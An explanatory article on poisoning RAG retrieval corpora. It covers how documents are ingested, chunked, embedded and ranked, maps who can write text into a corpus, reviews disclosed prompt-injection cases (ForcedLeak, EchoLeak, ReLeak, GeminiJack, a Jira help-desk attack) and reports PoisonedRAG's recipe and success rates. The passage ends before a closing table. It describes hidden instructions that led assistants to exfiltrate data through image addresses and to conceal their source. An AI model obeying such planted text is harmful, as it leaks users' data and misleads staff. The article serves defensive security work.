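# Poisoning a retrieval corpus through document ingestion: who can add documents, and how tenancy, permissions and deletion shape the risk

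## What is a retrieval corpus, and how do documents get into it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. A search finds stored text relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer with that text in its prompt. The retrieval corpus, or corpus for short, is the collection of text that the search covers. It can hold Wikipedia articles, news archives, a company's internal wiki or its customer correspondence.

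*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. On its own, a language model stores information in its weights, the numbers set by training, and changing those takes more training. To show that a corpus is easier to change, Lewis and colleagues built one searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. Without retraining, the system got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018 when it used the copy from the matching year, but 12% and 4% when it used the other copy. Lewis and colleagues count it as an advantage that this kind of memory is "human-writable". This helps keep answers up to date, but it also lets anyone who can write to the corpus change the answers.

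A software firm might run a help assistant for many client companies. Each client is a tenant, one of several organisations that share the same installation. The corpus holds manuals that administrators write, wiki pages that employees write, and support tickets that anyone can file. Suppose somebody files a ticket about a forgotten password and adds a comment saying which email address to write to for a reset. The address is wrong, either by mistake or on purpose. Several pieces of software handle that ticket before its text appears in an answer.

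### From the ticket to the index

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source to response into six stages: the external source, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the response. Ingestion covers everything that happens to a document between leaving its source and becoming searchable.

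Documents enter the corpus when a person uploads a file, a crawler copies a website page by page, or a connector copies content from another system. Connectors matter most in workplaces. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* lists more than 100 ready-made ones for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant, including connectors for Google Drive, Confluence, Salesforce and Jira. Microsoft's *Zendesk Ticket connector overview* describes one that indexes tickets from Zendesk, a customer-support platform, but not the files attached to them. Onyx, which makes workplace search software, has a Zendesk connector that also copies the comments on each ticket, so it would copy the wrong email address too. Once an administrator decides to include tickets in the corpus, the connector copies them automatically, without anyone approving each one.

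The next step is to extract plain text. Software strips the markup from a web page, pulls the characters out of a PDF or runs character recognition on a scan. Its output can differ from what a person sees on the page, which attackers can exploit. Xu and colleagues list a toolkit, PhantomText, that hides malicious text at this loading stage.

Chunking then cuts the text into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks. Chunk size is a compromise. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a large chunk can obscure its main idea, while a small one can split a thought in two. The later stages work on chunks rather than whole documents. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that a malicious document may match a question well as a whole and still fail because some of its chunks don't survive those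 stages. A short malicious ticket is less likely to fail this way because it probably fits in one chunk.

Finally, an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. The system stores the embedding in the index along with the chunk's text and some labels. The assistant searches the index and never goes back to Zendesk to look at the ticket.

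### How the search picks a chunk

An embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it and looks for the nearest chunks. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

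Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the question "How do I reset my password?" has the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5.

| Chunk | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Manual: resetting a password | (4, 3) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Wiki page: logging in from home | (12, 5) | 56 / 65 = 0.86 |
| Manual: reading an invoice | (4, −3) | 0 / 25 = 0 |
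| Ticket with the wrong address | (6, 8) | 50 / 50 = 1 |

The system passes only the k nearest chunks to the model, a rule known as top-k. With k set to 2, the model receives the password manual and the wiki page until the ticket is indexed. The ticket then ranks first and displaces the wiki page. The ranking doesn't depend on whether a chunk is true or who wrote it. A ticket that repeats the user's question almost word for word will score well, and people with the same problem tend to use the same words.

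Some systems skip the division and rank by the plain sum, the dot product. In this example the wiki page then scores 56, the ticket 50 and the password manual 24, so the manual's correct instructions are not retrieved. The formal account of retrieval in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) allows either measure, and it also allows separate encoders for questions and stored texts. In practice k is larger than 2 but still small, even when the corpus holds millions of chunks. Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10, and the experiments in *RAGuard* (2026) use 5.

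Comparing the question with every chunk takes time proportional to the size of the corpus, so large systems use approximate search. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced a widely used method, HNSW. It links each embedding to some of its neighbours and arranges the links in layers. The top layer has few items and long links, while the bottom layer has every item and short links. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to the linked item closest to the question, and drops down a layer when no link brings it closer. It can miss some of the true nearest neighbours, and the share it finds is called its recall. HNSW can add new items one at a time without rebuilding the graph, which makes it practical to add tickets throughout the day.

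Many systems then run a second model, a reranker, which compares the question with the shortlisted chunks more carefully and reorders them. The highest-ranked chunks go into the prompt with the question, and the language model combines them with what it learned in training. If one of those chunks is poisoned, an employee who asked about a password may get a fluent answer containing the wrong address.

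### A copy with its own permissions and timetable

The ticket now exists in both the ticket system and the index, and the people who manage the original do not automatically manage the indexed copy.

An access control list (ACL) records who may read or change a document. Microsoft's synced connectors add each item's content, metadata and ACL to the index, and the assistant uses the copied ACL to decide who can see the item. The copy can differ from the original. According to Microsoft's *Deploy the SharePoint Server connector*, an administrator can choose a setting called "Everyone", which lets any user in the organisation see the content regardless of its permissions in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing system. Onyx doesn't sync permissions from Zendesk. Its connector indexes whatever the connector's account can read, and an administrator makes the indexed content available to the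 whole organisation or to chosen groups. A ticket that only a few support agents could open in Zendesk may therefore reach every employee through the assistant. This could expose confidential information and, if the ticket is wrong, give more people a wrong answer.

The index is also updated on its own schedule. By default, Microsoft's SharePoint Server connector runs an incremental crawl every 15 minutes to pick up recent changes and a full crawl of the entire source once a day. The Zendesk ticket connector supports the same schedule. Microsoft's connector FAQ explains that incremental crawls do not handle deletions, so an item deleted from the source stays in the index until the next full crawl. On the default schedule, new text can become searchable in about 15 minutes, while deleted text may stay in the index for a day. According to an older Microsoft guide, administrators can schedule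 crawls as far as four weeks apart.

Permission changes also used to wait for the full crawl. The Microsoft 365 Roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), marked as launched in October 2026, describes more frequent updates, so guides that still give a delay of up to 24 hours may be out of date. The entry does not mention deletions, which products handle differently. Onyx's Zendesk connector, for example, removes a document when it is deleted in Zendesk. An index that no longer matches its source is called stale. Even a prompt deletion may be only a soft deletion, which hides the record from searches but leaves its data in storage.

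Some systems ingest documents continuously, with little or no schedule. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) covers systems that split, embed and insert new text while they are answering questions. It defines a malicious item as successful if a targeted question retrieves it before the defenders contain it.

Microsoft also has federated connectors, which avoid the second copy by fetching content live from the source under the user's own identity instead of indexing it. itelio's *Introducing Federated Copilot Connectors* (2026) carries Microsoft's announcement of their general availability. These connectors remove the stale copy and the mismatched ACL, but the assistant can still fetch false statements from the source.

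### Poisoning the corpus, poisoning the model, and injecting instructions

Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents so that the system gives other users the answers an attacker wants. The term was originally narrower. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used it for planting passages that the search would return for many unrelated questions, and they counted an attack as successful if at least one such passage appeared in the top results. Their passages read unnaturally, and most carried no message. Zou and colleagues chose the questions and false answers in advance and measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. In both cases the attacker can write to the corpus. *RAGuard* specifies that this attacker has no access to the model's weights,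 other people's questions or the prompts.

Corpus poisoning leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike training-data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, a study of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, argue that this makes an attack easier to mount and harder to trace. It is surely easier to mount, since filing a ticket requires no access to a training run. The claim about tracing is more doubtful. If the system records which chunks went into which answer, somebody can find, read and delete a bad chunk, which nobody can do with a bad weight.

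Indirect prompt injection is closer to corpus poisoning and easily confused with it. In an injection, the planted text contains an instruction, which the model follows as if the user had given it. The comment with the wrong email address is a false statement, whereas a comment telling the assistant to ignore all manuals would be an injected instruction. Both would enter the same index through the same connector, as part of a ticket.

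An experiment in *ConfusedPilot* shows that the payload can affect whether an attack succeeds. In an imaginary company, a saleswoman shared a fake report claiming that jacket sales had collapsed. When a director asked Copilot about those sales, it presented the fake and genuine reports side by side, with links to both, and the contradiction exposed the deception. When RoyChowdhury and colleagues added phrases such as "This document trumps other documents" to the fake report, Copilot stopped showing the genuine one. Their conclusion that false information alone is not enough held for one fake report against one genuine report in a 2024 product. But Zou and colleagues reached success rates of 90% or more with five planted texts per question, relying on false statements rather than commands.

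The distinction also matters for defence. Xu and colleagues note that detecting injected instructions can reduce harm once a chunk has reached the model, but does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning. A wrong email address, for example, contains no command to detect. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the security project OWASP also lists prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings separately in its 2026 list of risks.

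### What can go wrong with the help assistant

Untrusted people may be able to add text to a retrieval corpus. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the corpus of a typical RAG system as mostly static, with sources known in advance and limited write access. *DenialRAG* (2026) instead assumes that the operator controls the search, the model and the prompt, but that the text comes from editors, indexers, third parties and colleagues. An assistant that indexes tickets fits the second description. The firm may carefully control who edits its manuals, but a stranger's comment on a ticket can still compete with them for the same five places in the prompt.

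If all the tenants' chunks are stored in one index, only a label or a filter keeps one company's tickets out of another company's answers. If that label or filter fails, the system can expose private text. It can also show one company's instructions, honest or malicious, to another company's staff, who have no reason to suspect that the answer came from outside.

Deleted text may stay searchable. If a support agent spots the wrong address in a ticket and deletes the ticket from Zendesk, the assistant may still give out that address because it answers from a separate copy in the retrieval corpus.

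## Who can put text into the corpus?

The index contains whatever the connectors copy, so anyone who can create or change something that a connector picks up can write to the corpus. Suppose three administrators are the official editors of the help assistant's manuals. A manager asked who writes the corpus would probably name those three and leave out everyone else with this access. A write path is any route by which a person's text ends up in the index, even if nobody set it up for that purpose.

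### How to list the writers

The operator starts with the connectors' settings, which show every source the index draws on, and notes which kinds of item the connector copies from each source. For a ticket, these may be the description, the comments or the attachments. The operator then makes one list of who can create and who can edit each kind of item.

Other systems may also create items in a source automatically. Willison, in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, points out that companies often connect Zendesk to Jira, where their developers track work, so that an incoming support email becomes a Jira ticket. An operator who checked only Jira's user accounts would miss everyone who can send a support email. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security group, demonstrated an attack through this connection. They disguised a support request as an error report and hid instructions in it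 for a developer's AI coding assistant to search the company's code for a secret credential and send it to an outside website.

Chains like this are easier to trace in a diagram with a dot for each person and each system, an arrow from each person to every system they can write to, and an arrow from each system to every system that receives its content. A person is a writer if following the arrows from their dot can lead to the index.

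The table applies the method to the help assistant, in a firm of 200 employees that has also connected its support team's calendar.

| Source | Item | Who can create or edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals | Pages | 3 administrators |
| Wiki | Pages and comments | 200 employees |
| Ticket system | Descriptions | Staff of the client companies; anyone who emails the support address |
| Ticket system | Comments | Support agents; whoever filed the ticket; anyone copied into the email thread |
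| Ticket system | Attachments | The same people, if the connector copies attachments |
| Support calendar | Invitations | Anyone who knows the team's email address |

The official list of people who could add text to the corpus had three names. Including everyone who can edit the wiki brings the total to 200. All of the clients' staff can also add text, as can anyone with an email account, by writing to the support address. Closing one route would barely shorten the list. For example, if the firm stopped indexing ticket descriptions, strangers could still add text through comments and calendar invitations.

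An operator can test the list by sending a harmless but unusual sentence along each route and searching for it a day or two later. Finding the sentence shows that the route is open, but failing to find it doesn't show that the route is closed, because the connector may not have run yet or the chunk may have ranked too low.

How much trouble each writer on the list could cause before somebody found them depends on what identity the source records, whether anyone reviews the text before it becomes searchable, and how hard the writer would be to trace.

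### Administrators and service accounts

An administrator can change the corpus directly by editing a manual, or indirectly by connecting a source. Connecting a source usually has the larger effect, because everyone who can write to that source, including people who gain access later, can then add text to the corpus.

Two administrators can also open a write path that neither of them intended. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that stores replies to a contact form on a company's public website as leads (possible customers). A marketing team might turn this on, and months later a different team might give an AI agent access to the leads. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they let strangers write text that the agent will read. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, a 2025 flaw called ForcedLeak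 could have affected any organisation that used Salesforce's AI agents with Web-to-Lead enabled.

Administrators normally work under named accounts, and business software tends to log changes to its settings, so a bad connection is fairly easy to trace. Review is a weaker safeguard. A colleague may have to approve a new connector, but the obvious check is whether it will expose confidential documents, and the reviewer may never ask who can write to the source.

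Service accounts are logins for software rather than people. A script might use one to post release notes to the wiki, which lists the account as the author, and nobody reads the text before it goes up. Anyone who can change the script or the data it publishes can add text to the wiki this way, so they belong on the list of writers too. An investigator tracing a false sentence has to work out who those people are, and if several engineers share the account's password, it may be impossible to tell which of them was responsible.

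### Employees, customers and partners

Employees sign in before they edit a company wiki, and the wiki keeps each version with a name and a time, so an edit is easy to trace to an account. An edit usually appears at once, and no one reviews it unless a colleague notices something wrong. In *ConfusedPilot*, the saleswoman who shared a fake report used an ordinary employee's access.

The name on a page shows who saved the text, but someone else may have written it. If a support agent pastes a customer's useful explanation into the wiki, the customer's words appear under the agent's name. An attacker with an employee's stolen password can deliberately save text under that employee's name.

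Customers who upload files are harder to trace. The service knows which client company an account belongs to, and perhaps which person, but it may need the client's help to find out who actually used it. The most likely check on an uploaded file is a malware scan, which won't detect a false sentence in a clean PDF. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) relays an example from the security company Barracuda, in which a CV contained hidden text instructing an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. A job applicant has to give a real name to benefit, and so is easy to find, but someone who uploads a file to harm a competitor has no such reason to give theirs.

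Partner companies often get limited access. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, describe a hypothetical attack in which an intruder takes over a partner's email account and uses it to submit a request for a product improvement. The company would see a familiar name on the ticket because the request came from the partner's real account.

### Forms, tickets and emails from strangers

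Someone who fills in a public form can type any name. A website may record the sender's network address, which can help an investigator but often doesn't identify a person. An email's sender field is also weak evidence of who sent it. Mascellino describes a phishing email in which the "From" and "To" addresses matched the same mailbox. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, so it looked like ordinary internal correspondence. Nobody reviews such messages before they reach the ticket system or the inbox, because those systems are meant to receive messages from strangers.

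Security researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can get text into deployed AI products this way. Most of their demonstrations aimed to steal data through indirect prompt injection. Some of the products searched an index, while others opened a ticket or a customer record when an employee asked about it. In both cases the text entered the company by the same kind of route, and a false statement could enter that way too.

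On 28 July 2025, Noma Security, a company that tests AI products, told Salesforce about ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. As The Hacker News (2025) describes it, an attacker put instructions in the description field of a Web-to-Lead form. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked Agentforce to process new leads. The agent followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions. It looked up sensitive information about leads and sent it in an image request to a domain that Salesforce's software trusted. The domain's registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy it for as little as $5.

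Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July, according to a timeline from Nudge Security, another security company. On 8 September, Salesforce regained control of the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. Noma's findings became public on 25 September. The fix stopped agents from sending data to unapproved addresses, but strangers could still fill in the form, which Salesforce could hardly have prevented without removing the feature.

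Seven months later, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) described another attack through a public lead form on Agentforce. It also began with text from an unauthenticated visitor, but this time the agent returned the customer data by email. The same researchers found that text in a SharePoint form could trigger connected actions in Microsoft's Copilot and send customer data to an attacker's email address. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits both discoveries to Capsule Security and records that Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches. The second Agentforce case suggests that blocking only the routes by which data can leave is a weak defense, because the operator has to find every route while the attacker can keep using the same way in.

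Outsiders can also add text through support tickets. In June 2025 Waizel and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. It relied on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. An outsider filed a ticket that contained hidden instructions. A support engineer then processed the ticket with an AI tool that the outsider had no access to. Acting with the engineer's permissions, the tool collected internal data the outsider wasn't allowed to see and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

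Waizel and colleagues suggest that many companies with public service portals could be targets. They work for Cato Networks, which sells a product for controlling AI tools. Their demonstration is good evidence that the route existed, but it doesn't measure how many portals had a vulnerable AI tool behind them. Atlassian warns its customers about the general risk, describing AI models as "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

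For email, the best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs found in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker had no account at the target company and could not query Copilot, and could only email an employee who sometimes used it. The email had to pass the spam filter, and it contained only text that resembled business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot followed the instructions hidden in the email and put sensitive details into the address of an image, which the employee's software fetched automatically. The attack is called zero-click because the employee didn't have to open a link.

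The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it in the answer. The employee would therefore see no sign that an outsider's message had affected the answer, and an investigator with only that answer would not know where to look. A record of the retrieved items would have included the email. Microsoft had a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions, but it did not detect the ones in this email.

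Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Aim Security, the parent company of Aim Labs, then became part of Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026 the same team published a sequel, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more zero-click chains in the same product. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that each chain began with an email that the victim never opened, and that Copilot retrieved it when the victim asked an ordinary work question. The data then left by a different route in each case: an image address, a file that Copilot created, or program code that Copilot ran.

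Cato reported these flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed them one at a time on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Each new ability that Microsoft had added to Copilot had also created another way for data to leak. Email from strangers remained searchable throughout, because people want to search their email.

### GeminiJack

GeminiJack, another Noma discovery, affected Google's enterprise search. The attack worked through a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, all of which outsiders can send to a company. The vulnerable products were Gemini Enterprise, a set of AI assistant tools for companies, and Vertex AI Search, a platform for building search systems.

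Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes how a company exposed itself. Its administrators chose which sources Gemini could search, such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs. Gemini then had continuing access to those sources to answer any user's questions. Anyone who could share a document with an employee, or send them an email or an invitation, could then add text to the corpus.

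An attacker wrote an ordinary-looking document about a common business subject and hid instructions in it. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma's example of a document about budgets, which the attacker shared without sending a notification, so employees might not have known it existed. When an employee later asked Gemini to show the company's budgets, the search retrieved the attacker's document because it matched the question, and placed it in the prompt.

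Gemini treated the hidden text as part of its instructions. It searched the emails, calendars and documents that the company had given it permission to read, looking for terms the attacker had chosen. It then added an image to its answer, with the search results in the image's address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent those results to the attacker's server in an ordinary web request. The employee still received the budget information and had little reason to suspect anything.

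The attacker only had to guess a subject that somebody would eventually look up, without knowing what the employee would ask, and budgets are a safe guess. A false budget figure could have entered the same answer in the same way.

SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that Noma released a video of the attack extracting information from a Gemini Enterprise installation. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description of its findings was accurate. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reports Noma's broader claim that an attacker could use one injection to take years of email and entire document collections. The video supports the mechanism, but the coverage gives no success rate or measure of how much data a single answer could carry, so the broader claim is a judgement about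 potential damage.

Accounts differ on when Noma found the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media give June 2025, while SecurityWeek gives May. Paganini gives 05/06/25, which could mean 6 May or 5 June depending on the date format, and this may explain the difference. Noma reported the flaw to Google the day it found it. Google confirmed receipt in August and worked with Noma on a fix, which was in place by November. Noma published its findings on 8 December 2025.

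Google changed how both products interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise, so the two no longer share language-model workflows. These changes appear more extensive than blocking one kind of image address. Noma reports that the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. But Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, and that Noma did not know whether Google cleaned the incoming text, changed how the software parses it or rebuilt the pipeline. Customers therefore can't tell from the published accounts how much an outsider's document can still influence an answer.

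Google's software records the account that shared a document, so a company could probably find the account behind a GeminiJack attack once it had identified the document. The account may not reveal who the attacker is, since anyone can open a free account under an invented name.

### Routes that nobody thinks of as writing

A person can also add text to a corpus without sending a document, just by visiting a website. Web servers log requests, and those logs can include text that the visitor's software supplied. Tenable (2025), a security company, showed that an attacker could put instructions into a web request to a service on Google's cloud platform, and the service would log them. When an engineer later asked Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI helper for cloud customers, to summarise the log, the attacker's text could make the summary display a phishing link.

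Tenable reported this to Google in December 2024, and Google removed clickable links from the summaries. The engineer would still see the attacker's text with the web address written out. In the help assistant's case, a false reset address would be just as harmful without a clickable link.

A firm that adds logs to its corpus so that engineers can ask questions about past failures lets anyone who can reach its website add text to that corpus. Firms rarely list logs among their documents, and nobody reviews each line before it is stored. The writer is typically recorded as a network address.

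### Public wikis and crawled websites

If a corpus draws on public websites, anyone who can write on those sites can put text into it. On a company's own site that may be a handful of employees, but on a discussion forum it is everyone with an account, and on a shop's site with product reviews it includes customers. Barracuda's examples include poisoned web documentation that could lead a coding assistant to add a line to login software so that it sends passwords to an attacker. Programmers routinely consult web documentation, so a software team's corpus might well contain it.

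Wikipedia lets people edit most of its pages without registering. Editors' real identities usually remain unknown, but a public history shows every change and when it was made, and volunteers can undo a bad edit within minutes. A false sentence may be harder to find in a private ticket system, even one that records its users' names, because few people can read the tickets.

Those volunteers correct the live page, but a false edit that has been indexed stays in the index until the next crawl. Suppose a crawler visits once every 24 hours and a volunteer removes a false edit after 30 minutes. If the edit comes at a random moment, the chance that the crawler copies it is 0.5/24, or about 2%. If it is copied, it stays in the index for 24 hours, so the average exposure is 2% of 24 hours, or about half an hour, the same as on the live page. An attacker who can work out the crawler's timetable can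 make the edit just before a visit, and it will stay in the index for a full day even if it is removed from the page within minutes. A one-off copy of the whole encyclopedia, like the ones Lewis and colleagues used, keeps any false edit that was live when the copy was made for as long as the copy is used.

Control of a website can also change after an operator has checked who owns it and added it to the crawl list. If a small supplier lets its domain expire, a stranger can buy it and publish new instructions at the old addresses, which the crawler could then collect. ForcedLeak also involved an expired domain, but that domain received stolen data rather than supplying documents.

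### The assistant as a writer

An assistant's answers can enter its own corpus if people save them where a connector will find them. Suppose a support agent asks the help assistant about password resets and receives the wrong address from the poisoned ticket. The agent saves the answer as a wiki page for colleagues. The connector copies the page, and the index now has two chunks with the wrong address. They can take two of the five places in the prompt and appear to confirm each other. The wiki chunk has an employee's name on it, and deleting the ticket won't remove it.

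Some tools save their output automatically. In the partner-account scenario that Waizel and colleagues describe, a product manager uses an AI tool to reply to a partner's request. Hidden instructions in the request make the tool comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake company page. If a connector indexed those comments, a single outside request would add hundreds of internal entries to the corpus. One of the ReLeak chains also had Copilot create Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files. The researchers used the files to get data out, but a connector that indexed the folder would treat them as new documents.

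The document's recorded source may be the assistant's service account or the employee whose request prompted the answer, rather than the person who supplied the false statement. To find that person, an investigator needs a record of which chunks went into the answer and must trace each one. This is much harder if the firm keeps no such record or if an assistant also wrote one of those chunks. Whoever reads the answer before saving it has to review it, but they may miss the false statement because they asked the assistant about something they didn't know.

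### Have real attackers used these routes?

Nearly all of these cases are demonstrations by security researchers, who reported the flaws privately and published after the vendor had issued a fix. Microsoft found no sign of real attacks through EchoLeak, and Faisal reports that Cato knows of none through ReLeak. One entry in OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) states that no harm had been reported, while another states that the flaw caused direct harm. The first entry fits the news coverage better, since none of that coverage names a victim.

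There is some evidence from real attackers, most of it from 2026. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack on AI agents. In October, Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign. Its emails carried a password-protected attachment to trap the human recipient and hidden instructions for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda also gives what it describes as a real-world example of an invoice email with a hidden block that told the assistant to list a change in a supplier's payment details as a priority task.

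The invoice resembles the case of the help assistant's wrong email address. It was meant to put a false statement into an answer that an employee would act on, and it arrived by a route open to anyone. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's account does not mention any assistant that obeyed the instructions or any company that lost money. Attackers have begun to write text for AI systems to read, but it is less clear how often they succeed. These reports also do not document a criminal planting false text in a company's shared index to mislead its staff over time.

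Such an attack could easily go unnoticed. Paganini quotes Noma as saying that GeminiJack gave no warning signs and triggered no traditional security tools. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention its source. A false statement would leave even less evidence, since no data has to leave the company. An employee who followed a wrong instruction from the assistant might conclude that the assistant had made a mistake.

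## How few documents does it take to change an answer?

One document can be enough. PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues that became the model for this research, used five texts per question. Newer attacks use fewer texts or target a whole topic instead of a single question. All of these attacks depend on what else the search finds, and an assistant with plenty of good documents on a subject is much harder to mislead.

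### Getting retrieved and being believed

Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a poisoned text. The search must return it among the top-k results for the target question (the retrieval condition), and a model must produce the attacker's answer when that text is its only context (the generation condition).

The two can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank very high but contains no answer for the model to adopt, while a persuasive false statement may rank too low for the model to see it. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text P from two parts:

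P = S ⊕ I

The symbol ⊕ means that one part follows the other. I contains the false claim, and S gets the text retrieved.

They had GPT-4 write I as a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, then checked that a model would give that answer after reading it. One to three attempts were usually enough. For S they simply used the target question, since nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. This is the black-box version, in which the attacker can't see the corpus or query either the search or the answering model. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the embedding model and adjusts S to bring the whole text as close to the question as possible:

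S = argmax Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I)), taken over candidate texts S′

Here f_Q and f_T turn questions and stored texts into embeddings, and Sim measures how similar they are. The extra knowledge made little difference. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, both versions succeeded on 97% of the questions in one test collection.

Support tickets often have this two-part form, with a question such as "How do I reset my password?" in the subject line and the answer in a comment underneath. FAQ pages have it too, so people who have never heard of embeddings can meet the retrieval condition by accident.

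The planted text doesn't always need to include the question either. When Zou and colleagues planted only the question (S), the attack almost never worked, but planting only the false text (I) succeeded on 57% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection. A clear false statement on the right subject, including an honest mistake on a wiki page, often gets retrieved without help.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

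Zou and colleagues used three public collections of questions, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions contains real Google searches and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, with 5.2 million passages. MS-MARCO has Bing searches and 8.8 million web passages. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question, and planted five texts for each. The search returned five results.

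The experiments covered eight answering models. In the black-box version of the attack, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. GPT-4 did so for 97%, 93% and 92%, and every model did so for at least 88% of the target questions in each collection.

The scoring was slightly generous because it counted any output containing the false answer as a success. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly credited Andrew Lloyd Webber. When Zou and colleagues checked the answers by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%.

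The models tested are also old. Besides PaLM 2, which Google has since withdrawn, and GPT-4, they were GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The percentages are out of date, but the texts still reach the prompt in the same way.

### Why a share of the corpus is the wrong measure

Five poisoned texts among 2,681,468 passages are about 0.0002% of the corpus. But the model receives only the five chunks that the search returns, and the poisoned texts made up 96% of those chunks on average.

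In another test, Zou and colleagues used a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages. The poisoned share was one passage in 4.2 million, about an eighth of the earlier share, but success on the Natural Questions targets fell only from 97% to 95%.

It makes more sense to count places in the top-k. If an attacker plants n texts and h honest chunks rank above all of them, the planted texts take n or k − h places, whichever is smaller. With n and k both 5, they take all five places when h is 0, two when h is 3, and none when h is 5, no matter how many more texts the attacker adds. Corpus size isn't part of this calculation, so a larger corpus helps only if it contains more honest chunks that match the question better than the planted texts do.

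Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were malicious and measured how often PaLM 2 gave the false answer.

| Poisoned texts among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single poisoned text changed about half of the answers even though it was retrieved alongside four clean ones. Retrieving more texts weakens the attack, but slowly. With k raised to 50, five planted texts made up only a tenth of those retrieved, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

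### Honest documents that answer the same question

A legitimate passage retrieved alongside a poisoned one offers little protection if it doesn't answer the question. For example, a passage about an airline's history may rank highly for a question about its founder without naming the founder, which leaves the poisoned text as the only one with an answer.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on the same questions with the same search software, using GPT-4o-mini to answer. The researchers found that, for most questions in the original Natural Questions corpus, the search retrieved only one text with the correct answer. They then made two larger versions of each corpus by adding 5 or 30 correct texts per target question.

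The table gives success rates for black-box PoisonedRAG and for a version of CorruptRAG, an attack that presents the correct answer as outdated. Both attacks planted five texts per question.

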